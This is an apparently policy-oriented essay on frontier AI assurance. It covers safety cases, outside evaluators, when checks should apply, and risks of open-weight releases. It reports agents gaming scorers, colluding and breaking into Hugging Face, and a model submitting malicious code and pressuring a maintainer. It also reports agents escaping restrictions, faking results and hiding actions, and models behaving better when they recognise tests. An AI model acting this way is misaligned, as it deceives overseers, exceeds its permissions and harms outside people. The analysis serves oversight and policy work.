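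Withholding the results is even harder to defend. Days after Trump signed the June order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) asked officials to let CAISI keep publishing, and noted that its reports on security flaws in the Chinese company DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. Budd is a Republican who supports the NSA's role, so the letter was not an attack on the order. AISI, by comparison, publishes what a model achieved and can leave out the details an attacker would want.

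Secret rules also favour the companies allowed to see them. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), more than two dozen groups from left and right warned that sharing a framework with only the largest companies could entrench them and disadvantage smaller and open-source laboratories. Semafor reports that the nonprofit Protect Democracy has sued for information under the Freedom of Information Act. In Fortune's *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to release it "baffling". The worst case is that a president delays one company's model and quickly approves a friend's. Outsiders could detect this only if they knew how long each review took and how it ended, and publishing those facts would not help hackers.

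Some parts of the benchmark will have to stay classified, which raises the question of who will check the evaluators' work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and take no money from the developers, assess the evidence, while government officials still make the decision. Reviews would cost more and take longer, and the delay would be a serious drawback under a 30-day limit.

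## Safety cases and independent checks

A safety case requires the developer to explain why its model is safe enough for a particular use, and the developer should not proceed with the model until someone accepts the explanation. This reverses the burden of proof in President Trump's order, which lets a company release its model whatever officials find.

The change matters most when the evidence is thin. Suppose a rule lets a model's safeguards miss at most 1 in 100 attempts at misuse. Testers make 200 attempts and one succeeds. The measured rate of 1 in 200 is within the limit, but after so few tests the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1 in 42 or as low as 1 in 3,900. These results would not prove that the company broke the rule or that it complied, so whichever side had the burden of proof would fail.

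More tests might settle whether the company met the limit. If testers made about 475 attempts and still only one succeeded, the company could show with 95% confidence that it did. A safety case gives the company a reason to pay for those tests, and it already has the model, the staff and the records. A regulator may have none of these. AISI, for example, lost access to new American models in September.

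The drawback of safety cases is that a company that must prove its model safe will look harder for proof than for problems. The value of a safety case therefore depends on how well other people look for faults in it.

A safety case has to support a limited claim about a stated use, to a chosen level of confidence. Critics sometimes object that nobody can prove a negative, such as that a model will never help a terrorist, but a safety case does not require such proof.

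### A short safety case for a biology model

Britain's nuclear industry introduced safety cases in 1965, and operators of offshore oil and gas installations have had to write them under regulations made in 1992. Feakins and colleagues quote a standard definition, under which the case must show that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". It has four parts:

- **Claim:** what is safe enough, for which use, and how safe that is.
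- **Evidence:** test results, design records and experience in use.
- **Argument:** the reasons why this evidence supports the claim.
- **Assumptions:** whatever the case relies on without proving it.

Suppose a company wants to sell access to a model with extensive knowledge of biology. The company's main claim is that releasing the model will add less than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance that someone without laboratory training makes a dangerous pathogen, provided the model stays on the company's servers. Three smaller claims support this one. All the figures in this example are invented.

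| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives novices little practical help, even without safeguards | In a laboratory trial, novices who used the company's previous model did no better than novices who used only the internet | The new model is not much more helpful than the old one |
| The model refuses nearly all dangerous requests | Testers made 3,000 attempts to get round its refusals, and none succeeded | Real attackers are no more inventive than the testers |
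| The company catches people who get past the refusals | Staff opened 100 accounts that imitated misuse, and the monitoring system caught 95 | Real misuse looks like the imitation |

The argument is that a novice would have to get past the refusals, escape the monitoring and then receive enough help to succeed in a laboratory, and that all three will almost never happen together.

The weakest step is the assumption in the top row, because the company has tested one model and wants to release another. If the new model is much better at explaining why an experiment failed, the case depends entirely on the refusals and the monitoring. These may fail together, since somebody could get past both by breaking a dangerous project into innocent-looking questions. A good reviewer would ask for a trial of the new model, or for a case that still holds if the model is very helpful.

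### A trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the AI models available in mid-2025. Both groups worked in a real laboratory that summer, attempting tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from its genetic code.

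Only four of the 77 people with AI and five of the 76 without it finished the core set of tasks. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. In growing cells, for instance, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times.

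The trial is good evidence that the models of 2025 could not turn a beginner into a virologist. Those models did well in written biology tests, but little of that ability carried over to the novices' laboratory work. The trial is much weaker evidence that the models gave no help, because so few people finished that it could not rule out AI having doubled the share who did. It also tested only novices, and a trained biologist might get more help from the same model.

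The trial cannot show what the models of late 2026 would do, because it ended in August 2025. By the time its results appeared in February 2026, companies were selling newer models. OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after GPT-6 Astra. At that pace, a developer that ran a three-month trial for every model would not finish one before the next model was ready.

A company could still honestly use an older trial if its safety case stated when the result would expire. For example, it might agree in advance to repeat the trial once a new model outscored the tested one by a set amount on troubleshooting questions. Until it repeated the trial, it would have to assume that the new model helps novices more than the old one did.

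### When a model recognises the test

The evidence in the table's second row is weaker than it looks if the model can recognise a test.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 of every 100 real tasks of some kind, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers will see it misbehave in only 1 of every 1,000 tests, and so will think it ten times safer than it is. Recognising tests also makes a run without failures weaker evidence of safety. By the earlier rule of thumb, 3,000 tests without a failure support an upper limit on the failure rate of about 1 in 1,000. If the model recognised 90% of them, only the other 300 count, and they support a limit of about 1 in 100.

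In practice, testers don't know the 90% figure. They can look in the model's written reasoning for signs that it recognised a test, but a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI found that models that often reason about how they will be scored obeyed warnings more often in real work than in similar tests, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* (2026). A model that concludes nothing real is at stake may break rules it would otherwise follow. Whether recognition makes the model look better or worse, the test no longer measures how it behaves outside the test.

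OpenAI's answer is to make tests more realistic, watch models in real use, and use AI agents to search for bad behaviour that fixed tests miss. The company accepts that such a search depends on the agents' methods and access, and that it does not show how often a problem occurs. The search can therefore reveal that a safety case is wrong, but it can't provide a failure rate for one.

### What AI safety cases leave out

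Safety engineers would be surprised by how heavily such a safety case relies on tests of the finished product. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, published in March 2026, Feakins and colleagues compare the safety cases that AI researchers have sketched since 2024, many of them at AISI, with the practice of older industries. They conclude that AI researchers have adopted the name and diagrams of safety cases, and drawn on their reputation, without adopting enough of the method.

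Critics' main complaint is that AI safety cases cover too little of a system's life. Aircraft makers rely on careful design as well as tests, but AI safety cases mostly cover the decision to release. In effect, a model counts as safe because nobody has found a serious fault in the finished product. They argue that a proper case starts before development and continues until the company retires the system.

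For the biology model, such a case would begin with the training data. Feakins and colleagues note that developers cannot remove every dangerous text from so much data, so developers would have to record what else they did, such as training the model to refuse, and what risk remained. They would also record the side effects they accepted, such as a model becoming more inclined to flatter people after training on human ratings, and someone at the company should sign that decision.

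Other faults are more technical. In a published framework for cyber risk, the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of attack rests directly on test results, with no argument for why failing a set of tests means that the model cannot do something. AI safety cases also tend to count only catastrophes, often defined as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars of damage. This leaves it unclear whether a model that pursues the wrong goal is a hazard from the start or only once the damage is large enough.

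Engineers use the term "paper safety" for a safety case that a company writes after it has decided to go ahead. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has criticised safety cases for frontier AI on similar grounds, arguing that they encourage bad reasoning and that developers should focus on collecting evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. Their reply answers his criticism only if the people who write the safety case are willing to record evidence against it.

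The events of 2026 support the complaint about timing. The agents that broke into Hugging Face escaped from a test, so a safety case written for the model's release would not have stopped them. The comparison with aircraft is limited, though, because an engineer can explain why a wing will hold, but nobody can say in advance exactly which abilities a training run will produce. AI developers will therefore have to rely on tests more than aircraft makers do, even if they make every earlier decision carefully.

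A month after that paper, Ziosi and colleagues reviewed the open problems in managing frontier AI risk and sorted them into three kinds. In the first, researchers do not yet agree; in the second, AI companies' practices conflict with established risk management; and in the third, the right practice is known but companies have not adopted it. The review deliberately proposes no solutions, but these categories are useful to anyone who wants to put the burden of proof on developers. A regulator could already require a company to list the foreseeable ways of misusing its model, and refuse the safety case until it did. But if a safety case lacks a method that nobody has invented, refusing it amounts to a ban until the science improves.

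The review also casts doubt on whether a chatbot can have a "given application" at all. Most existing standards for AI risk date from when each system did one job. A frontier model's capabilities depend on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it, and methods for predicting misuse are immature. A company can write a convincing safety case for a model that helps radiologists read scans, but for a general-purpose model it has to address one danger at a time, and it can't be sure it has listed them all.

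### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI took up the idea in two steps. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. The guidelines, as summarised by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, work roughly like this:

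1. The team explains how it will train the model to behave, contain it and monitor it.
2. Another team member writes a dissent, which looks for holes in the case and gives a separate view of the risk. The training team has to reply.
3. The head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist review the case, and any of them can veto the run.
4. During the run, training pauses automatically if nobody responds in time to a high-priority alert.
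5. If somebody discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company starts its plan for pausing every affected run.

This largely answers the complaint that AI safety cases start too late, and the written dissent is a sensible protection against safety that exists only on paper. However, The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not what happens when staff or customers start using the model. OpenAI addressed this on 18 November, when it announced that it had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release.

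There is some evidence that people inside OpenAI can stop a release. In September the company abandoned its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests showed that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and quicker to act without permission. Sam Altman called the decision normal, since customers would not have liked the model. Such a decision would be harder if the model were dangerous and customers badly wanted it.

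In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz called the guidelines much better than current practice but doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worried that they work through a list of known dangers. He also thought that a model's attempt to do something forbidden should count as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. This seems right, because a blocked attempt shows that the safety case was wrong to assume the model would not try.

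Everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, but the guidelines give auditors enough access to check a safety case. It therefore matters who the auditors are and what they may publish.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI both brought in outside evaluators in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so evaluators would see the evidence and give the public their conclusions. A month later, OpenAI announced four assessors and linked them to its promises under the White House Accord, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports.

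The terms differ greatly. The terms for Anthropic come from *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story published by NDTV. Most of the terms for OpenAI come from the announcements Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits on access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No veto. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public |
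| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | A narrow review | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Four months, with staff OpenAI has approved | OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
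| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | That run only, at first | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with selected models and staff | No public results about models that only OpenAI's staff use |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Described only as "deep access" | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some findings |

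OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication.

METR's position at Anthropic is the strongest. Six of its staff have company computers, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR's right to challenge a redaction in public is valuable because readers at least learn that something is missing and that METR thinks they should see it. SecureBio's biology review is on much weaker terms. For a safety case like the one above, SecureBio is the outsider best qualified to judge the weakest step, but it cannot publish without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom later.

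Under an unusual rule at OpenAI, Apollo cannot publish what it is told in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent proof. For example, if an engineer said that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week, Apollo would need confirmation or proof before publishing this, though it could report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. The rule keeps gossip out of the reports, but it also gives OpenAI some control over whether Apollo can publish the kind of fact that a safety case is likely to omit.

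In September Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz noticed a larger gap, which is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. California accuses the company of failing to follow them.

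An earlier exercise shows that outside evaluators can be useful, but that the public may hear little of what they find. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring. They found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators could not reveal what OpenAI had removed from the summary. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this.

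Access is also less useful when reviewers have little time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and so much material that they left most of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was often wrong or overconfident.

Evaluators also depend on employees who feel free to talk. In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had helped lead its safety case programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the dismissals had left former colleagues afraid to work openly with outside experts. OpenAI replied that an investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" over sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, according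 to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but even if OpenAI is, engineers who are unsure what they are allowed to share will probably tell assessors less.

An evaluator's independence also depends on who pays it. Anthropic's other evaluator is the consultancy Accenture, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in their arrangement over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic thinks the money should come from a pooled fund or from government, and is paying directly because neither source exists. Anthropic deserves credit for acknowledging this, but Accenture is still not independent.

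*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) discusses Anthropic's comparison of METR's team with the examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison fails in an important respect, because a bank cannot choose its examiners, negotiate what they may see or send them home.

### Companies that ask for regulation

In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each proposed that the law should require testing of frontier models. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, summarises his company's plan, the *Blueprint for Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. He lists common requirements for testing and independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity, incident reporting rules, better national preparedness, and shared measures of how far AI has come in improving itself. He also concedes that frontier companies now "largely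 set their own rules".

OpenAI wants the duties to cover only the few well-funded laboratories with the most capable systems, so the common worry that such rules would shut out newcomers is fairly weak here. It has also endorsed California bills, including some it had previously declined to support, that would register AI auditors and create a process for designating qualified assessors.

The stronger worry is that if Congress made independent assessment compulsory and copied existing arrangements, the companies would in effect have written the rules for their own inspection. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own outside reviewers. Reuters reported in October that both had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, though Anthropic later became more flexible. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027.

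OpenAI, for example, wants shared capability limits to depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss the gains that models make by reasoning step by step. OpenAI has published its models' scores, but it calculated them with internal code, so nobody outside the company can check them. OpenAI may well be sincere, and it did not have to publish the scores, but a regulator that adopted this measure would still depend on the company to say when its model had exceeded the limit.

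Legislators can avoid this without rejecting the companies' proposals. They could require developers to pay into a common fund, as Anthropic's view of funding suggests, and have a public body choose the assessors, set their access and decide disputes over redactions. The companies would still contribute what they know about testing but would lose control over who tests them and what the public is told.

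## Whether assurance is due before release, internal use or training

A public body that chose the assessors would also have to decide when they assess a model. Most existing rules, including China's filing system and President Trump's June order, apply at release. The main exceptions are the EU's code, which also covers development and internal use, and California's SB 53, which also requires summaries of risks from internal use.

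There are good reasons to require assurance before release. Release is a public event with a date, whereas outsiders rarely know when a company starts training a model or lets its staff use it. By then, testers can examine a finished model instead of a plan for one. Release also brings in many more users, some of whom will try to cause harm.

The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that in June 2026 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted AI models to pass technical inspections before they are released, as aircraft do. But the comparison also supports earlier checks, since an aircraft maker needs permission for test flights long before it can sell the plane. Medicines regulators likewise approve trials on people before they approve a drug.

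### Two attacks during testing

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. About 200 of the tasks were impossible, and the agents tried to trick the automated scorer. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged some 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, according to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*. The attack was part of their effort to trick the scorer, as Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) explains.

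California is suing OpenAI over this testing. A rule that applied only at release would not have covered the model mainly responsible. It was an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A check before the test could have made the company explain how it would contain the agents. OpenAI would also have needed a way to stop them quickly. It began a security response on 5 July, after an internal service that the agents were misusing had failed, but the agents still broke into Hugging Face days later.

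AISI had a similar failure in its own laboratory that month. It ran one cyber test 122 times on seven models, with live internet access and some safeguards switched off. In 10 of the runs, agents took action against real people or organisations outside the test. Shivam reports in *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test* that 17 of the 19 such actions came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and the other two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, but a human reviewer rejected the code. On 28 July, the last of four days of testing, AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems and contained the incident within about an hour.

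Anthropic had already supplied Mythos 5 to customers by then, so a check at release would have missed the problem for a different reason. Such a check applies to a model with the safeguards customers get, but AISI had removed some of those to measure what the model could do.

AISI's researchers later replayed the test in simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. A developer that asks a model about its intentions before giving it to staff could therefore get reassuring answers from a model that would still attack.

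These incidents complicate the case for compulsory testing. Tests of dangerous abilities often give dangerous tasks to a model with reduced safeguards, so more tests create more opportunities for an escape. AISI (2026) concluded that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected. A law that requires testing should therefore also set rules for the laboratories that run the tests, including the government's own.

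Ordinary work inside AI companies carries some of the same risk. In May 2026 METR published a study of agents that developers were using internally. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the study documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for instance by escaping their restrictions, faking results or hiding what they had done.

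The check before release should probably still be the most demanding, because a badly protected model available to millions of people could do far more damage than either July incident did.

### OpenAI's eleven-day pause

OpenAI first slowed down in August, when it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release, kept its largest planned training run on hold and expanded its monitoring. The added monitoring increased the computing needed to run the monitored models by an estimated 20%. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) also describes a new rule that staff should pause the work after a serious alert if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

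On 20 September an agent in training found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot from an environment that was supposed to be offline. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added two independent layers of blocking.

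OpenAI resumed training without live internet access, and its agents now practise on stored copies of web pages. The company will keep this restriction until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that it has not specified what those safeguards would be.

OpenAI can also stop the output of its research models centrally within 35 seconds of an order. The control is in the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function, and the models also stop if the control system fails. The 35 seconds don't include the time people take to decide to give the order. If that caused most of the delay in September, a faster switch would have saved little time. OpenAI's other change may matter more, because it stops a job automatically if monitors detect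 that a model has reached the internet.

OpenAI tests this containment by having its strongest models attack it. The models found flaws in almost every service that had provided limited internet access during training, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. This test is useful, but it relies on existing models to check containment that has to hold the next one.

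OpenAI's safety reviews, which accompany its safety cases, separate three stages of a model's life:

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main safeguards | Check before the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment | Containment and monitoring | Tests of its alignment and of how easily people can monitor it |
| Staff use | The internet, staff messages, source code and company systems | Alignment, filters against misuse, and monitoring | More safety tests, with outside testers for the most capable models |
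| Release | Whatever its users connect it to | Alignment, filters, and investigation of suspicious accounts | None, because this is the last stage |

The review before staff use is the main improvement on older practice. Staff use gives the model access to the systems OpenAI uses to build and run its other models, so a bad decision at this review could compromise later safeguards too. OpenAI still sets the tests and decides whether its model has passed, and a committee of its own foundation's board provides oversight.

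A company that stops also loses time that its competitors can use. OpenAI made this point on 30 November, when Altman and Brockman proposed shared standards for the industry. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

### Amodei's five principles

Amodei published his own proposal the same day. He had already argued in September for slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that work on safety could keep up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, now set out five principles for legislation that would apply to frontier companies before training and internal use as well as at release:

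1. Companies would assess the risks of each new frontier model when they begin to train it and when their staff begin to use it, in addition to assessing it for release. They would also disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk, under a defined procedure.
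3. Independent evaluators would work inside every frontier company with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A company with a significantly more capable model would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future ones. An agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt.
5. An agency would set capability thresholds and block the training or deployment of models that crossed them without matching improvements in safety and security.

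Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care.

The principles would have covered OpenAI's research model, but a risk assessment done before training has no model to test. It would have to rely on the previous model's behaviour, a forecast of the new one's abilities, and evidence about security and containment. A regulator could reasonably refuse to let training start because the computers are insecure, but would find it much harder to refuse because of something the finished model might do. Amodei also leaves "unacceptable" undefined, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* points out that the essay gives no values for the thresholds in the fifth principle.

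### What a waiting period would do

The fourth principle targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models. Companies already do this to some extent. Amodei thinks the full version, in which each model builds its successor without human involvement, would be dangerous and may soon be possible.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model could build a better successor in 10 days. With no required wait, there could be 36 generations in a year. A 90-day wait before each new model is used would stretch each generation to 100 days, allowing fewer than four a year. The same wait delays a company much less while people still do a large share of the research, because they can carry on with the previous model in the meantime. The wait therefore slows development most when AI is doing most of the work, which is also when people most need time to study each new model.

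A company could try to avoid the wait by making many small improvements, none of which counted as "significantly greater capabilities". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, assumes that the wait would apply to every improvement, and still finds the effect modest. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, and uses its model to estimate that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are middle estimates from very wide ranges.

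Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait and has postponed the start of pretraining for its next model, the phase in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, from November to January. Lifland estimates that the wait, if kept up, would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks. By the same modelling, the postponement of at least six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research continues, though Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low. But Anthropic postponed the run to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), so the value of the delay depends on how the company's engineers use the time.

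### Too weak or too burdensome

Lifland supports the first three principles but thinks making very capable AI safe would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and try to negotiate an international agreement. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

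Other critics doubt that officials could use the powers Amodei would give them. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, also of the AI Futures Project, argue that nobody can reliably determine a model's future dangers, so regulators who judged models one by one would end up endorsing reckless companies. This objection is serious because evidence is usually inconclusive at every stage, especially before training. Their project prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. Officials could enforce a cap without judging any particular model, but the cap would slow both safe and dangerous research.

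Mowshowitz worries that companies could write risk assessments that satisfy the law but reveal little. He notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and kept a separate policy for its own use. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI likes the essay but criticizes Anthropic's record. According to Common Dreams, he complained that the only federal bill the company had supported would have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models unless the models posed imminent catastrophic harm.

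Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, objects that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but doesn't address controlling the officials who could shut it down. He also expects that rules for companies with large legal teams will let those companies write the rules and shut out newcomers, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). His first objection has some force after the White House's secret framework and its sudden action against Fable 5, but the second is weaker because the principles cover only companies at or near the frontier.

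Critics could make a stronger case about the practical burden. A training run produces many intermediate versions of a model, and fully assessing each one would be unworkable, so the law would have to define when a model counts as new. American companies would also lose part of their short lead while they waited, unless China adopted a similar rule. Amodei called his company's six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Still, OpenAI stopped for 11 days and Anthropic postponed a major run, and both remain at the frontier. Companies of that size seem able to manage checks before training, at least if their rivals face them too.

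### When nobody can undo the release

Because nobody can recall an open-weight model, the assurance needed before its release should be correspondingly stronger.

Suppose a flaw in a model's safeguards would let criminals cause £1 million of damage a day, and the developer would discover it after 60 days. If the model is on the developer's servers (a closed release), the damage stops at £60 million. If the criminals have their own copies (an open release) and use them for three years, it reaches about £1.1 billion. Suppose also that wrongly blocking either release would lose £60 million in benefits. A regulator using the earlier formula, B / (B + H), should approve the closed release if the chance of such a flaw is below 50%, but the open release only if it is below about 5%.

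Three years may be too pessimistic. If another developer would publish an equally dangerous model within 90 days anyway, the open release adds only £90 million of damage and the limit rises to 40%. But two developers could again each justify their own release by pointing to the other's.

Many of the usual safeguards stop working once people have a model's weights. The developer can no longer monitor how they use the model, and they can retrain it to stop refusing requests. A company that plans to publish a model therefore has to build much of its protection into the training. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model still scored far higher than its predecessor, which got 33%.

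The safeguard made the model fail twice as often, but it removed only about a sixth of the improvement over the earlier model. If the score were the chance of success on each independent attempt, an attacker who tried twice would succeed at least once 96% of the time. Much of the remaining skill probably comes from general programming ability, which Moonshot could not remove without ruining the product. Someone with a copy of the model could also train it on the missing material. The filtering was still worth doing because it makes attackers do some extra work, but it is far from enough to make an irreversible release safe by itself.

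Moonshot released the model on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November, so for 12 days it could still have decided to withhold them. A regulator could require a longer interval, during which outsiders would attack the hosted model and try to retrain a copy in a secure laboratory. If the outsiders easily restored the model's hacking skills, the company could keep selling access without publishing the weights.

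Theft can irreversibly release a model without anybody deciding to publish it. Thieves can steal a model as soon as training makes it useful, so a company needs good security before training starts, even if most other evidence has to wait until there is a model to test. Anthropic plans to delay its January training run again if its security and other safeguards are not ready.

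## Who should set the limit, and the British proposals of 2026

Anthropic will decide for itself in January whether its safeguards are ready for the next training run. To do so, it has to estimate how likely the run is to cause harm, a technical question, and then decide whether to take that risk on behalf of everyone who might be harmed. Experts estimate the risk better than other people do, but they have no special authority to accept it.

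In AISI's first report on trends in frontier AI, for example, testers needed only minutes to find a general way round the safety rules of one generation of models, and several hours, about 40 times as long, for a later one. Nobody can tell from these figures whether several hours is long enough. A company selling a coding assistant might be satisfied, while someone worried about biological weapons might want months. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* explains that AISI did not intend to recommend policy. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, had made the same point in February 2025 in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, saying that AISI's staff are scientists and "are not politicians – nor should they be".

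The two judgements are not completely separate. If ministers allow a model to add at most 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a disaster, and AISI puts the added risk somewhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, the model passes on the low estimate and fails on the high one. Choosing between the estimates is also political, because it means choosing whether to risk allowing a model that exceeds the limit or blocking one that meets it. Whoever sets a limit therefore also has to specify how sure the experts must be that a model is below it. Otherwise the experts will make that choice themselves, perhaps without noticing.

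### Who could decide

AI companies currently set the limit themselves. They know their models best, but they profit from a release while other people bear much of the risk. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* reports that even OpenAI has argued that democratically accountable standards would be better than the current system. The article compares the current system to letting drug companies judge privately whether they have tested their medicines enough.

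AISI understands the tests better than any minister does. But companies now show AISI their unreleased models voluntarily, and they might show it less if it could block their release. A law could compel access, but AISI's staff would still have no mandate to decide what risks the public should run.

A regulator can treat every company alike and worries less than a minister about the next election. HSE has set limits for British industry for decades, although it based its limit for major accidents on a decision by ministers about Canvey Island.

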